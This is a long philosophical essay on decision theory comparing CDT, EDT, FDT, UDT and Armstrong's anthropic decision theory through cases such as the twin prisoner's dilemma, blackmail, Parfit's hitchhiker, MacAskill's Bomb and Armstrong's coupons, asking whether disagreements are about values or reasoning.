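Each assumption leads to a contradiction. Schwarz concludes that at least one of her options can't have a well-defined expected utility. He suspects that a weaker desire could also cause trouble. With these two fruits it wouldn't, because if maximising lowered her utility by only half a unit, she could take the apple, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, without contradiction. But the trouble would return if she faced two options that differed by less than half a unit.

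Twinky's selfishness, by contrast, concerns years in prison, not expected utility, so her table contains ordinary numbers that CDT, EDT and FDT can all use. The woman with the apple is a problem for the Humean, who wanted to exempt all ultimate desires from rational criticism. He can either call her desire irrational, and so concede that rationality does judge some ultimate desires, or accept that expected utility theory gives her no guidance, which is a fault in the rule.

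## The case for changing the agent's values and keeping the decision theory

Schwarz thinks that Twinky should confess, but he wouldn't build an agent like her. His 2018 review of a paper on FDT considers how to design agents who cooperate with their twins and stand up to blackmailers. Designers could either replace CDT or keep it and "tweak the agents' utility function". Twinky will stay silent if she cares enough about her clone, and a blackmailer's victim will refuse to pay if he is proud enough. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT and cares what happens to others, although he accepts that the agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

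The proposal fits his general view of games. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, games need no decision theory of their own, because each player should maximise expected utility given what the others may do. If two prisoners cooperate, someone who holds this view will look to the prisoners' desires or beliefs to explain why.

### How much Twinky has to care

Let *w* be the weight Twinky gives to a year in prison for her clone, relative to a year in prison for herself. At *w* = 0 she is as selfish as in the original case, and at *w* = 1 she cares about both equally. Each cell below shows her own sentence plus *w* times her clone's, so she prefers smaller numbers.

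| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky confesses | 5 + 5w | 10w |
| Twinky stays silent | 10 | 1 + w |

If the clone stays silent, Twinky does better by staying silent too when 1 + *w* < 10*w*, that is, when *w* > 1/9. If the clone confesses, she does better by staying silent only when 10 < 5 + 5*w*, that is, when *w* > 1. So if she cares about her clone less than a ninth as much as about herself, confessing still dominates and they both serve five years.

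Between 1/9 and 1, neither option dominates, and a CDT agent has to consider how likely her clone is to stay silent. Call that probability *q*. Staying silent is better if

q > 5(1 − w) / (4(1 + w))

At w = 0.25, Twinky needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that her clone will stay silent. At w = 0.5 she needs about 42 per cent, and at w = 0.75 about 18 per cent.

It is hard to say how confident she should be, because her best evidence about an exact copy is her own inclination. Whichever way she is leaning, she should expect her clone to be leaning the same way, which makes that option look better still. With w = 0.5, her weighted total is 7.5 years if both confess and 10 if she alone stays silent. It is 1.5 years if both stay silent and 5 if she alone confesses. Mutual confession and mutual silence are therefore both stable. Two CDT agents who each care half as much about the other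 as about themselves might each serve one year or five, depending on where their deliberation started.

Schwarz has w = 1 in mind when he says that silence becomes the dominant option, but at that value it is only weakly dominant. If the clone confesses, the two sentences add up to ten years whatever Twinky does, so she has no reason to prefer either option. She should stay silent if she thinks there is any chance that her clone will. But if she is certain that her clone will confess, CDT allows her to confess too. Two twins who care about each other this much could therefore get five years each if each is certain that the other will confess. For silence to be better whatever her clone does, Twinky would have to care more about her clone than about herself.

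EDT and FDT agents stay silent at all of these weights, including zero, because 1 + w is always a fifth of 5 + 5w.

Concern for others can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose that Twinky's partner is a selfish stranger who is 90 per cent likely to confess whatever she does. With w = 1, she minimises the expected total of both sentences, which is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. She therefore stays silent and can expect to serve 9.1 years herself. An FDT agent who cares only about her own sentence would see no connection between the stranger's choice and hers, so she would confess and expect 4.5 years. To protect his agent, Schwarz would have to make it care mainly about people who are likely to reciprocate.

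### Blackmail and pride

In Schwarz's *Blackmail*, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money, he can pay, or he can refuse and expose her as a blackmailer. Refusing makes his indiscretion public and hurts them both. If Donald follows CDT and has ordinary selfish desires, he pays. Stormy can work this out in advance, so she makes the demand.

Now suppose that Donald is proud and would rather have both himself and Stormy suffer than submit. With the figures from the earlier blackmail example, he refuses if his pride is worth more to him than $90,000, the difference between the cost of exposure and the cost of paying. A blackmailer who can recognise pride mostly leaves proud people alone. The victim's reason for refusing doesn't matter to the blackmailer, so CDT agents with enough pride do as well here as FDT agents.

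But the two kinds of agent behave differently if the blackmailer is bad at predicting. Heighn, the blogger who objected to altering the prisoners' values, works through a version in which Donald loses 1 if he pays and 9 if he refuses, and the blackmailer predicts his response with accuracy *p*. On average, an agent with a policy of refusing loses 9(1 − *p*), and one with a policy of paying loses *p*. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if *p* is above 0.9, while a CDT agent whose pride is worth more than 8 refuses whatever *p* is. If *p* is 0.5, the proud agent loses 4.5 on average, while an agent who pays loses 0.5.

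On the other hand, pride is easy to apply. Unlike an FDT agent, a proud man doesn't have to estimate how good the blackmailer is at reading him.

Pride also has to be added separately from concern for others, because concern alone would make Donald's position worse. Refusing to pay hurts both him and Stormy, while paying only moves money from him to her. If he cared about her money as much as his own, he would see no harm in paying. So the same concern for others that gets Twinky out of prison after a year would make Donald an ideal victim for blackmail.

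### What natural selection favours

Schwarz introduces his proposal in reply to an argument about evolution. Blackmail and the twin dilemma are artificial cases, but similar situations have arguably been common in human history. If people who made the supposedly irrational choice did better in them, natural selection should have favoured that choice, and perhaps a decision theory that recommends it. Schwarz answers that selection could have produced the same behaviour by changing what people want. For accounts of this, he recommends the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and chapter 6 of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

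Skyrms applies game theory to populations whose members come in types, each with its own way of playing. A type that does better than average becomes more common. If the members meet at random, defectors do better than cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a lecture, Skyrms (2007) points out that this can change if cooperators tend to meet cooperators and defectors tend to meet defectors. If they always do, cooperators do better, because two cooperators playing each other do better than two defectors playing each other.

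Twinky's prison sentences can illustrate this if each year served means fewer offspring. Suppose that half the population always stays silent and the other half always confesses. If they pair up at random, the silent half serve 5.5 years on average and the confessing half 2.5. If 80 per cent of each type meet their own type, the silent half serve 2.8 years on average and the confessing half 4, so silence spreads. The two types do equally well when about 71 per cent of each type meet their own type. A selfish EDT agent likewise needs to be about 71 per cent confident that her partner will match her choice before she stays silent.

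This is no coincidence. Skyrms (2002) gives the fitness of a strategy *B*, when pairing is not random, as

Fitness(B) = Σ P(Aᵢ | B) × Fit(B & Aᵢ)

Here P(Aᵢ | B) is the proportion of *B*-players whose partner plays Aᵢ, and Fit(B & Aᵢ) is how well a *B*-player does against such a partner. As Skyrms notes, the calculation is like the one for expected utility in Jeffrey's theory, the source of EDT's formula.

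The formula describes which behaviour will spread, but not what leads individuals to behave that way. They could stay silent because they care about people like themselves, because they reason as EDT agents do, or out of blind habit. So Skyrms's models support Schwarz's claim that altered values *could* produce this behaviour, but they don't show that selection worked on values and left CDT in place. A supporter of EDT could even cite the formula as evidence that EDT agents would have done well.

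Kinship is perhaps better evidence for Schwarz. Biologists use *inclusive fitness*, which counts an animal's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. If human concern followed the same pattern, *w* would be about 0.5 for a full sibling and 1 for an identical twin or a clone. Parents also seem to want their children to thrive, which is hard to describe as a peculiarity in how they choose.

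### Parfit's hitchhiker

The 2010 LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argued that human moral behaviour might come from purely selfish values combined with an unusual decision theory. Its main example is a version of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a perfect predictor called Omega will rescue him only if it predicts that he will pay it one cent after he recovers. Once he has been rescued, paying brings him no further benefit, so a selfish traveller who follows CDT would keep the cent. Omega predicts this and leaves him to die. EDT does not help him either, because once he knows he is safe, paying gives him no useful evidence about his rescue. An FDT agent would pay, so Omega would rescue him.

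Suppose a traveller has paid. Either he values Omega's having the cent more than keeping it himself, or he is entirely selfish but has a decision theory that can get people out of the desert alive. The post gives the same two explanations for parents who make sacrifices for their children and for prisoners who won't inform on their friends. It claims that the two explanations are observationally equivalent and that the decision-theoretic one is simpler. Anyone who comes out of the desert must have been disposed to pay, whichever explanation is right, so the values explanation seems to add an unnecessary fondness for Omega.

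A commenter called Perplexed preferred to assume that natural selection gave people a roughly rational decision theory and then adjusted their utility functions. Perplexed replaced Omega with an ordinary driver and described the rescue in three steps:

1. The hitchhiker promises to pay, which is rational.
2. The driver studies his body language, decides that he is probably not lying, and takes him to town.
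3. The hitchhiker pays, because breaking his promise would bother him more than losing the money.

If the price is $1,000, breaking his promise has to bother him more than losing $1,000. Perplexed treated the other two examples similarly. Parents' utility functions include their children's welfare, and those of real prisoners include a heavy penalty for being a rat. Perplexed allowed that AIs might need a new decision theory, but saw no need for one to explain these human cases.

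This account changes the example, though it seems a natural description of how people repay drivers. The original post rules out communication between the traveller and Omega by design, so the traveller makes no promise and would need some other motive for paying, such as gratitude. The account also requires people to be bad liars, as Perplexed recognised. A hitchhiker who could fake sincerity would get the ride and keep the money, and another reader objected that evolution has produced many organisms that learn to fake signals.

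I doubt that the two explanations are equivalent. Both predict this one payment, but they predict different behaviour if Omega rescued everyone regardless. The traveller would still pay if he wants Omega to have the cent, but not if he is selfish and pays only because his rescue depended on it. The explanations are also difficult to compare for simplicity, because the post never specifies the survivors' decision theory. Perplexed eventually accepted that simplicity doesn't favour either side. Perplexed's remaining argument was that we can measure a parent's concern for her children from her choices, whereas a selfishness that always makes her act as though she cared would be difficult to detect.

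### Loyalty to a past self

Elias Schmied's more recent *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid choosing between values and decision theory. Schmied suggests that supporters of FDT and UDT have discovered something real but wrongly classified it as decision theory. Everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts well, you should. Schmied goes further and asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, in every case, whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker out of loyalty to their past self, even if they still think paying is irrational. Schmied uses *commitment theory* for the question of when to make your future self choose irrationally, and leaves decision theory the question of which choices are rational.

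Schmied says this approach leads to the same choices as FDT in practice, even in a case where the agent burns to death, and avoids FDT's strangest claims about what is rational. But he prefers a different view. He says in a footnote that this one ultimately fails, and in his introduction to the series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he promises to defend the metaphysical claims he thinks the full theory needs.

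This loyalty could be what philosophers call *binding*. Schwarz agrees that you should bind yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem if you get the chance early enough. But he says your later self would then be an automaton carrying out your plan, no longer making a decision. A CDT agent can accept all of this, because binding herself beforehand causes the better result.

Schmied seems to mean something less mechanical, a psychological change after which a person would hate himself for betraying his earlier plan. That sounds much like Perplexed's dislike of breaking promises, except that the promise is to oneself. If so, loyalty belongs in the utility function after all, and enough money can outweigh it. A hitchhiker who would pay up to $5,000 to avoid feeling disloyal would hand over $1,000 but not $10,000. To match FDT at any stakes, his loyalty would have to outweigh everything else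 he cares about, or else work as a rule that he doesn't weigh against anything, and such a rule looks very much like a decision theory.

Loyalty also does less for Twinky than for the hitchhiker. If she commits to silence before she is copied, her clone inherits the commitment and both serve one year, which under CDT is a good reason to commit. If she first thinks of it after the copying, her commitment affects only her own behaviour, and under CDT she would do better to commit to confessing. Schmied argues that humans needn't worry about this kind of problem, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. That may be true of humans, but Twinky's clone is by definition as similar to her as anything could be. Schmied treats dealings with similar agents as a separate matter that depends on the choice between CDT and EDT.

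In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, someone Schmied addresses as Wei objects to giving up the word "rational" so early. Wei would rather keep looking for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. That would remove the awkward advice to be irrational, but we would still need to know what to do when the two parts conflict.

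### Two different questions

Heighn objects that changing the prisoners' values changes the problem. He compares it to changing what counts as a win in chess. The computer Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov by counting the opening position as a win, and a programmer whose algorithm plays chess badly should improve the algorithm and leave the rules of winning alone. He also objects that each case needs a different change in values, since Twinky has to care about her clone while Donald has to be vengeful.

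Schwarz agreed that new values make a new decision problem and said that this was his point. He was asking what kind of agent to build if we want it to do well for itself in realistic situations, and he thinks an agent who cares about others will often do better than an egoist. The review had called FDT's advice insane in all three of its main cases. He now said that the word was too strong for the twin case, though he still thought the advice was wrong.

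Heighn and Schwarz are mostly answering different questions. Heighn wants to know what Twinky should do given that she cares only about her own sentence, while Schwarz's proposal concerns what her designer should make her care about. Heighn says that he would build an agent who also cares about others, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would too. He objects only to the vengeful streak. So they agree about much of the design question, but that agreement doesn't show which choice is rational for a selfish Twinky.

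CDT agents with w = 1 get out of prison as early as FDT agents, so early release is not by itself an argument for FDT. Heighn replies that FDT agents do well whether or not they are selfish, while CDT agents do well only if they have the right values. This is true in the twin case if we measure how well agents do by their years in prison.

The design question also needs a measure of success that doesn't change with the design. If a designer could choose any utility function and then score the agent by it, she could make an agent who wants only to sit in a cell and count it as a success. Schwarz writes of agents doing well *for themselves*, which suggests that we should score them by something like their freedom or wealth, even if they have come to care about other things. By that measure, a caring Twinky gains four years.

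Even with a fixed measure, the best design depends on what the agent will encounter. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes FDT agents by offering them only bad options, and says a designer would then be wise not to build an FDT agent. Heighn finds this unfair, because someone could equally punish the followers of any theory. Schwarz replies that Newcomb's problem already punishes CDT agents. Heighn answers that it punishes people for taking two boxes, and that CDT agents are free to take only one.

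In 2022 a commenter, James, made a related objection under Schwarz's review. He treats thought experiments like the tests a programmer runs on code. A decision theory passes if it produces the strategy with the highest score, and he thinks that repairing a failure by adding to the utility function abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. Schwarz replied that someone first has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails all the tests in his post. James's worry still has some force, because if we can always rescue CDT by adding another desire, no bad result will count against it.

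A later exchange in the same comments describes a case where it is hard to see which desire to add. The original case had three identical autopilots flying a plane by majority vote, and Schwarz adapted it to three human pilots. The pilots have the same data, and each votes to carry on or divert. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be best to divert. One pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, and their disagreement would be a sign that something is wrong. A pilot who follows CDT therefore seems to have reason to vote for diverting. If all three reason this way, the plane diverts even when none of them has been affected. Pilots who follow EDT vote to carry on.

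These pilots already want the same thing, so making them care more about each other would change nothing. We could give each of them a desire to vote as if she were flying alone, but that would only make a CDT agent give EDT's answer. Schwarz found the case perplexing at first glance, and said it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

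## The case that rival decision theories differ in which copies they value

Schwarz treats values as something a designer could adjust while leaving CDT alone. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that in some cases the dispute between CDT and FDT is already about values. On this view, an agent who follows FDT behaves as if she values all her copies equally, while one who follows CDT behaves as if she is indexically selfish, valuing only the copy she is. The commenter concluded that the argument over which agent is "rational" is mostly about words.

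The comment appeared under *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a post by the blogger omnizoid in a debate with Heighn. Omnizoid thinks FDT is often a good account of what kind of agent to be, but a terrible account of what is wise to do once you are in a particular situation. In one of omnizoid's examples, some people are likely to exist only because they will cut off their own legs, which does them no good. Omnizoid says that FDT tells them to do it, since people with that disposition get more utility on average. But omnizoid argues that this gives a person who already exists no reason to do it, because "you don't care about other agents in the reference class."

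That seems to describe what someone wants more than how she should reason, and the commenter took it that way. In a footnote, the commenter granted that such a difference in preferences is strictly independent of CDT and FDT, but said that it leads to the behavior people usually attribute to followers of the two theories. If so, a CDT agent who values her copies should do what FDT recommends, and we can check whether she does.

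### MacAskill's Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised *Bomb* as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor has already forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. It put a bomb in Left if it forecast Right, and nothing there if it forecast Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in Left, and she will burn to death if she takes that box.

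A CDT agent takes Right and pays $100. So does an EDT agent who is sure she is not the simulation, because she can see the bomb and neither choice is evidence that it isn't there. MacAskill says FDT recommends Left. If the agent's procedure yielded "Left" on seeing a bomb, it would also have yielded "Left" in the simulation, the predictor would have put no bomb in the box, and she would have saved $100.

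MacAskill thinks this is clearly wrong because it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the best one. The AI researcher Abram Demski answers that FDT is meant to do well according to the probabilities that held before the agent looked, which make it almost certain that someone disposed to take Left will find no bomb and keep her $100. He compares an agent who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

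MacAskill also objected to this standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. If you should choose by your earlier probabilities, it seems you should order avocado. Demski replies that the earlier probabilities are for judging whole policies, and the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" does better than "order avocado regardless". The best policy in the sandwich case is to act on what you have learned, but in Bomb it isn't, because what you would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely you are to see one.

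CDT also has an odd consequence in the bomb case, because the predictor in effect decides whether the agent pays $100. A commenter under Heighn's opening post, *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT debate 1*, pointed out that a CDT agent takes whichever box has no bomb. If the predictor forecasts Right and plants the bomb, she takes Right, and if it forecasts Left and plants nothing, she takes Left, so either forecast comes true.

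### Utility functions without a marker

Dai had made a similar point about values in an earlier discussion of Bomb. He began by asking what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill's description does not specify.

Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, as anyone would, and the predictor forecasts Left. If the real agent then sees a bomb, the predictor must have made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. An updateless agent can adopt the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb" without making a bomb more likely, because the predictor never tests what she does when she sees one. UDT recommends Right, so there is no disagreement to explain.

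Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb. An agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Dai describes how an indexically selfish agent might reason. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She concludes that she should take Right.

A UDT agent can't reason like this, because her utility function has no marker for *me*. It can depend on whether the real person burned, but not on whether she was that person. Dai says UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies, and so can't give the intuitive answer in this version of Bomb.

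He later qualified this by saying that a UDT agent doesn't have to value her copies equally. She could count a year in the left-hand cell as twice as bad as a year in the right-hand cell. But the weights have to stay the same whatever she observes, so both twins would favour whoever was in the left-hand cell, even after learning which cell they were in.

Someone in the same discussion proposed a way to translate selfish values into a form that UDT can use. Let u(h, i) be an indexically selfish agent's utility for the uncentred history *h* when the marker is on individual *i*. Now add up these utilities for all her copies:

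u′(h) = Σᵢ u(h, i)

The proposal was that in many simple cases, an indexically selfish agent would prefer to commit to following UDT with the utility function u′. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, u′ is minus the total years both prisoners serve. Mutual silence then scores −2 and mutual confession −10, so a UDT agent stays silent. In Bomb, the simulation neither pays nor burns, so u′ depends only on what happens to the real person.

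This works in simple cases. Before an agent knows which of *n* copies she will be, she can give each possibility a probability of 1/n, so her expected utility in a history is u′(h)/n. If every history contains the same number of copies, dividing by *n* doesn't change which policy is best.

The person who proposed the translation saw that it could fail when the utility function doesn't distinguish between two agents who decide differently. Suppose a blow to the head has made Twinky's clone likely to confess whatever Twinky does. Because u′ still counts both prison sentences, Twinky would stay silent for her clone's sake and get little in return, which a selfish person wouldn't want.

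### A simulation that also sees the bomb

Suppose death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million, and the predictor errs once in a billion times, which keeps the arithmetic simpler than MacAskill's figure does. Her probability that she is the simulation depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real person will almost certainly see a bomb, so she is about equally likely to be either. If she expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb but the real person almost never does. So if she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation, with only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being real.

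An indexically selfish CDT agent takes Right whatever she expects. If she is the simulation, neither choice affects her, and if she is real, Right saves her life.

Now give a CDT agent the values that the LessWrong commenter associates with FDT. She cares what happens to the real person, whether or not that is her. If she is the simulation, her choice has a causal effect on him or her, because the predictor acts on it. In working out the effects of her own choice, she treats what the other copy would do as fixed, and she expects it to be whatever she expects of herself. Her expected losses are approximately these:

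| | Loss if she takes Left | Loss if she takes Right |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to take Right | $5,000,000 | $100 |
| She expects to take Left | $0.02 | $10,000,000 |

The $5 million comes from the 50 per cent chance that she is real and will burn. The $10 million comes from the near certainty that she is the simulation. If she is, and she takes Right, the predictor will plant a bomb, and she expects the real person to take Left and die.

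So whichever choice she expects to make looks far better to her than the other. If each copy independently takes Right with some fixed probability, the two options are equally good when that probability is just over one half. Left looks better when the probability is lower, and Right looks better when it is higher. The twins who cared half as much about each other as about themselves had the same difficulty.

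A UDT agent with the same concern for the real person avoids this difficulty. She takes Left because that policy costs the person one cent on average, while the policy of taking Right costs about $100. So concern for the real person can lead a CDT agent to act as FDT recommends, but doesn't guarantee it.

It can also lead her to take Left when an FDT agent wouldn't. If the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time, the policy of taking Left costs the real person $100,000 on average, while taking Right still costs about $99, so an FDT agent would switch to Right. A CDT agent who already expects to take Left would still expect to lose about $198,000 from Left and $9.8 million from Right, and would stay with Left.

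The selfish agent's choice also depends on her decision theory, not just her values. Dai's argument for Right is a dominance argument: it compares the options separately for the simulation and the real person, and Right is never worse. An EDT agent will accept this argument only if her choice is no evidence about which of the two she is, and here it is strong evidence. Given that she takes Left, the chance that she is real is about one in a billion, and she expects to lose one cent. Given that she takes Right, the chance is about even, and she expects to lose $50. An indexically selfish EDT agent therefore takes Left, even though she cares only about herself.

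One participant suggested that an agent who had made no commitment before seeing the bomb could still adopt UDT from that moment on and take Right. She would need a utility function that counted only copies who had made no commitment and had seen a bomb. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but said that she would no longer be *indexically* selfish. She would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before making the change.

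But the new utility function doesn't seem to be enough. With the original error rate of one in a billion, the copies who see a bomb still lose only a cent on average if the policy is Left, and about $100 if it is Right. To choose Right, she would also have to change how she reasons, by discarding the probabilities she had before she looked and treating the forecast as settled.

### Twins, ice cream and predictors without copies

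Heighn was surprised that Dai saw any merit in the commenter's claim. In a reply in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, he says that FDT doesn't value anything by itself, because the values have to come from a utility function. His example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent gives no weight to her twin's prison sentence, yet FDT recommends silence, as Schwarz also says.

This seems to refute the idea that an FDT agent must care about her copies. Carlsmith's example of twins with their utopias and paperclips also counts against it.

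The commenter replied that the claim was about scenarios in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the others, such as Bomb and the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. It was never meant to cover the twin case, where both prisoners gain from mutual silence and neither has to make a sacrifice.

A simple case of sacrifice comes from a comment under *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. Somebody copies you and lets one of the copies choose between having one scoop of ice cream and giving the other copy two. Nobody has predicted anything, and the other copy has no decision to make. A CDT agent who is indexically selfish takes the one scoop. CDT and UDT agents who value both copies equally give the other copy two. As the commenter said, the difference between CDT and UDT agents here comes from what they value. The commenter was defending FDT and thought that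 indexical selfishness was to blame for the apparent trouble.

The claim also works well for transparent boxes, provided that the predictor runs a simulation that sees both boxes full. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and a CDT agent who cares how much the real person gets sees $1,000 and $1,000,000. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 makes it very likely that the real person will find the million. If she is real, leaving it costs her $1,000.

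If she expects to leave the $1,000, she is about equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, so leaving it gains the real person roughly $490,000 on average. If she expects to take both boxes, she is more likely to be the simulation, and the gain from leaving the $1,000 is about $970,000. She therefore leaves it whatever she expects to do, as an FDT agent does. This reasoning works better here than in Bomb because a real person who follows the policy gives up only $1,000 rather than her life.

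But both results depend on the predictor running a simulation that the agent might be. Suppose Bomb's predictor instead proves a theorem about what the agent's decision procedure will yield, without ever running it. Then there is no second copy, and the agent knows she isn't a simulation. A CDT agent takes Right however much she cares about copies, because there are none to help. FDT still recommends Left, because the predictor's proof and her choice depend on the same procedure. In this version, concern for actual copies can't reproduce FDT's advice.

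A defender of the values claim could reply, as someone suggested in the discussion of Dai's argument, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, whether or not the predictor calls it a simulation. This would restore the second copy, but it requires the strong assumption that a proof about a person can be conscious.

Another option is to also value people who might have existed. A commenter who disagreed with omnizoid described a gamble in which you receive $20 if a coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. On average, you gain $9.50. But if you stop caring about your other variants once the coin has landed tails, you won't pay, so you can't credibly promise in advance to pay. By then, the variant who would have received $20 is only someone who might have existed, not a copy of you in another room.

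You would pay for that variant's sake only if you valued what happens in a history you know isn't the actual one. We could write this into a utility function by weighting each possible history by its probability before the coin toss, but this is very close to following UDT. If "valuing all your copies" includes valuing these merely possible people, the commenter's claim holds, but mostly because it describes part of a decision rule as a value.

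Heighn also seems to have been drawn to considering only the actual situation. In an exchange about Bomb, he said that once you are in the situation with the bomb, "all that matters is the bomb." Another LessWrong user corrected him, since a UDT agent who sees the bomb still gives weight to what happens in situations without one. Heighn then said he was asking which decision theory he would choose to follow if he knew in advance that he might run into Bomb.

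### Values or words

Dai called the commenter's observation a fair point. He thought it explained why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but wasn't the only difference between CDT and UDT. He rejected the conclusion that the debate was mostly about words. He considered what to do about humans' indexical values a big open problem. He wasn't satisfied with telling people who have such values to use CDT, because they would have an incentive to modify themselves if they could, and would then give up both CDT and the values. This leaves open whether that incentive counts against the values.

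Dai seems right that something substantial is at stake. In the version of Bomb without a simulation, two people could agree that they care only about their own survival and money, agree on every fact about the predictor, and still disagree about whether to take Left. Avoiding the word "rational" wouldn't settle their disagreement, because one would take Left and burn while the other would pay $100 to take Right.

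Some of the dispute is about words. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks academic decision theorists lack interest in LessWrong's theories largely because they disagree about what decision theory is for. Omnizoid and Heighn fit this description fairly well. Omnizoid grants that the agents FDT describes often do better and denies only that this makes their choices rational, while Heighn asks which theory he would want to run.

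*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues instead that the underlying disagreement is about metaphysics, although online debates about FDT keep returning to the meanings of "rational" and "decision theory". For example, an agent who thinks that she and the simulation are making a single choice may not regard the contents of Left as fixed when she decides, while an agent who thinks that there are two separate choices probably will. The two agents could disagree about this even if they valued exactly the same people.

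### Armstrong's coupons

In Bomb, an agent's values are hard to separate from her way of reasoning, because both affect what she does. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) gives an example in which the decision theory stays the same and only the agents' attitudes to their copies vary.

A machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Everyone it creates may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should they be willing to pay for it?

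Let the price be *x* pounds. The people are identical, so on tails they either both buy or both refuse. An altruist who wants the largest *total* benefit counts both purchases, and so expects

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

She should buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. An altruist who wants the largest *average* benefit expects

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

The average altruist should buy the coupon only if it costs less than 50p. At 60p, the total altruist expects to gain 10p and buys, while the average altruist expects to lose 10p and refuses. They agree about the coin and the machine, and both know that any copy will choose as they do.

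For selfish agents, Armstrong finds that the answer depends on what selfishness means. He calls the two people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so if Snow White exists alone, nothing that happens matters to her. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one of them exists, she values that person as herself, whichever it is. The benefit that each kind of agent assigns to buying is as follows:

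| | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| Total altruist | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Average altruist | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish Beauty | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish Beauty | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

So at 60p, a physically selfish Beauty buys the coupon and a psychologically selfish one doesn't. This is awkward for the proposal to translate selfish values by adding them up. The physically selfish values of Beauty and Snow White add up to the total altruist's, and a physically selfish Beauty would buy at the same prices as the total altruist. But the psychologically selfish utilities of the people who exist in each history also add up to the total altruist's values. The total altruist would pay up to 67p, while a psychologically selfish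 Beauty would pay no more than 50p. Adding up the values changes the decision in this case because tails creates more people than heads.

The decision theory behind these prices is Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), which he describes as a version of UDT and FDT for problems about who or where you are. It uses *linkings*, which restrict the combinations of choices that two agents could make, such as "We will both choose the same thing." A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents will make it true by believing it. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probability of ½ for each side of the coin.

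Armstrong's example supports the commenter's claim that valuing other copies can change what an agent does. But his agents all use the same decision theory, so the example doesn't show that supporters of different theories merely have different values. For the selfish agents, his argument also needs the principle that two problems should be treated alike if their possible linked choices and payoffs match. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle because it seems to assume something like EDT.

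He also shows how little we can infer from the price somebody pays. Take two total altruists. One follows EDT and gives tails a probability of ½. She treats her purchase as evidence that any copy will buy too, so she counts both coupons and pays up to £2/3. The other follows CDT and gives tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three people who could be in her position exist only if the coin landed tails. She counts only the coupon that she buys herself, and expects

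2/3 × (1 − x) + 1/3 × (−x) = 2/3 − x

She also pays up to £2/3. These two women care about the same people and buy at the same prices, but they follow different decision theories and disagree about the probability of tails. A physically selfish Beauty who follows ADT would be indistinguishable from either of them.

If ADT is right, much of what looks like disagreement about probability in such cases is disagreement about whom to value. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists the same implication among UDT's unsolved problems. He isn't sure the implication is correct, and if it is, he doesn't know where these preferences about copies would come from. Few people have a settled view about whether they would want to maximize the total or the average benefit to their copies.

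## The case against indexically selfish values

Some people think it is a mistake to care only about whichever copy you turn out to be, and that the odd results in these cases count against selfishness rather than any decision theory. The blogger omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, drew this response in 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

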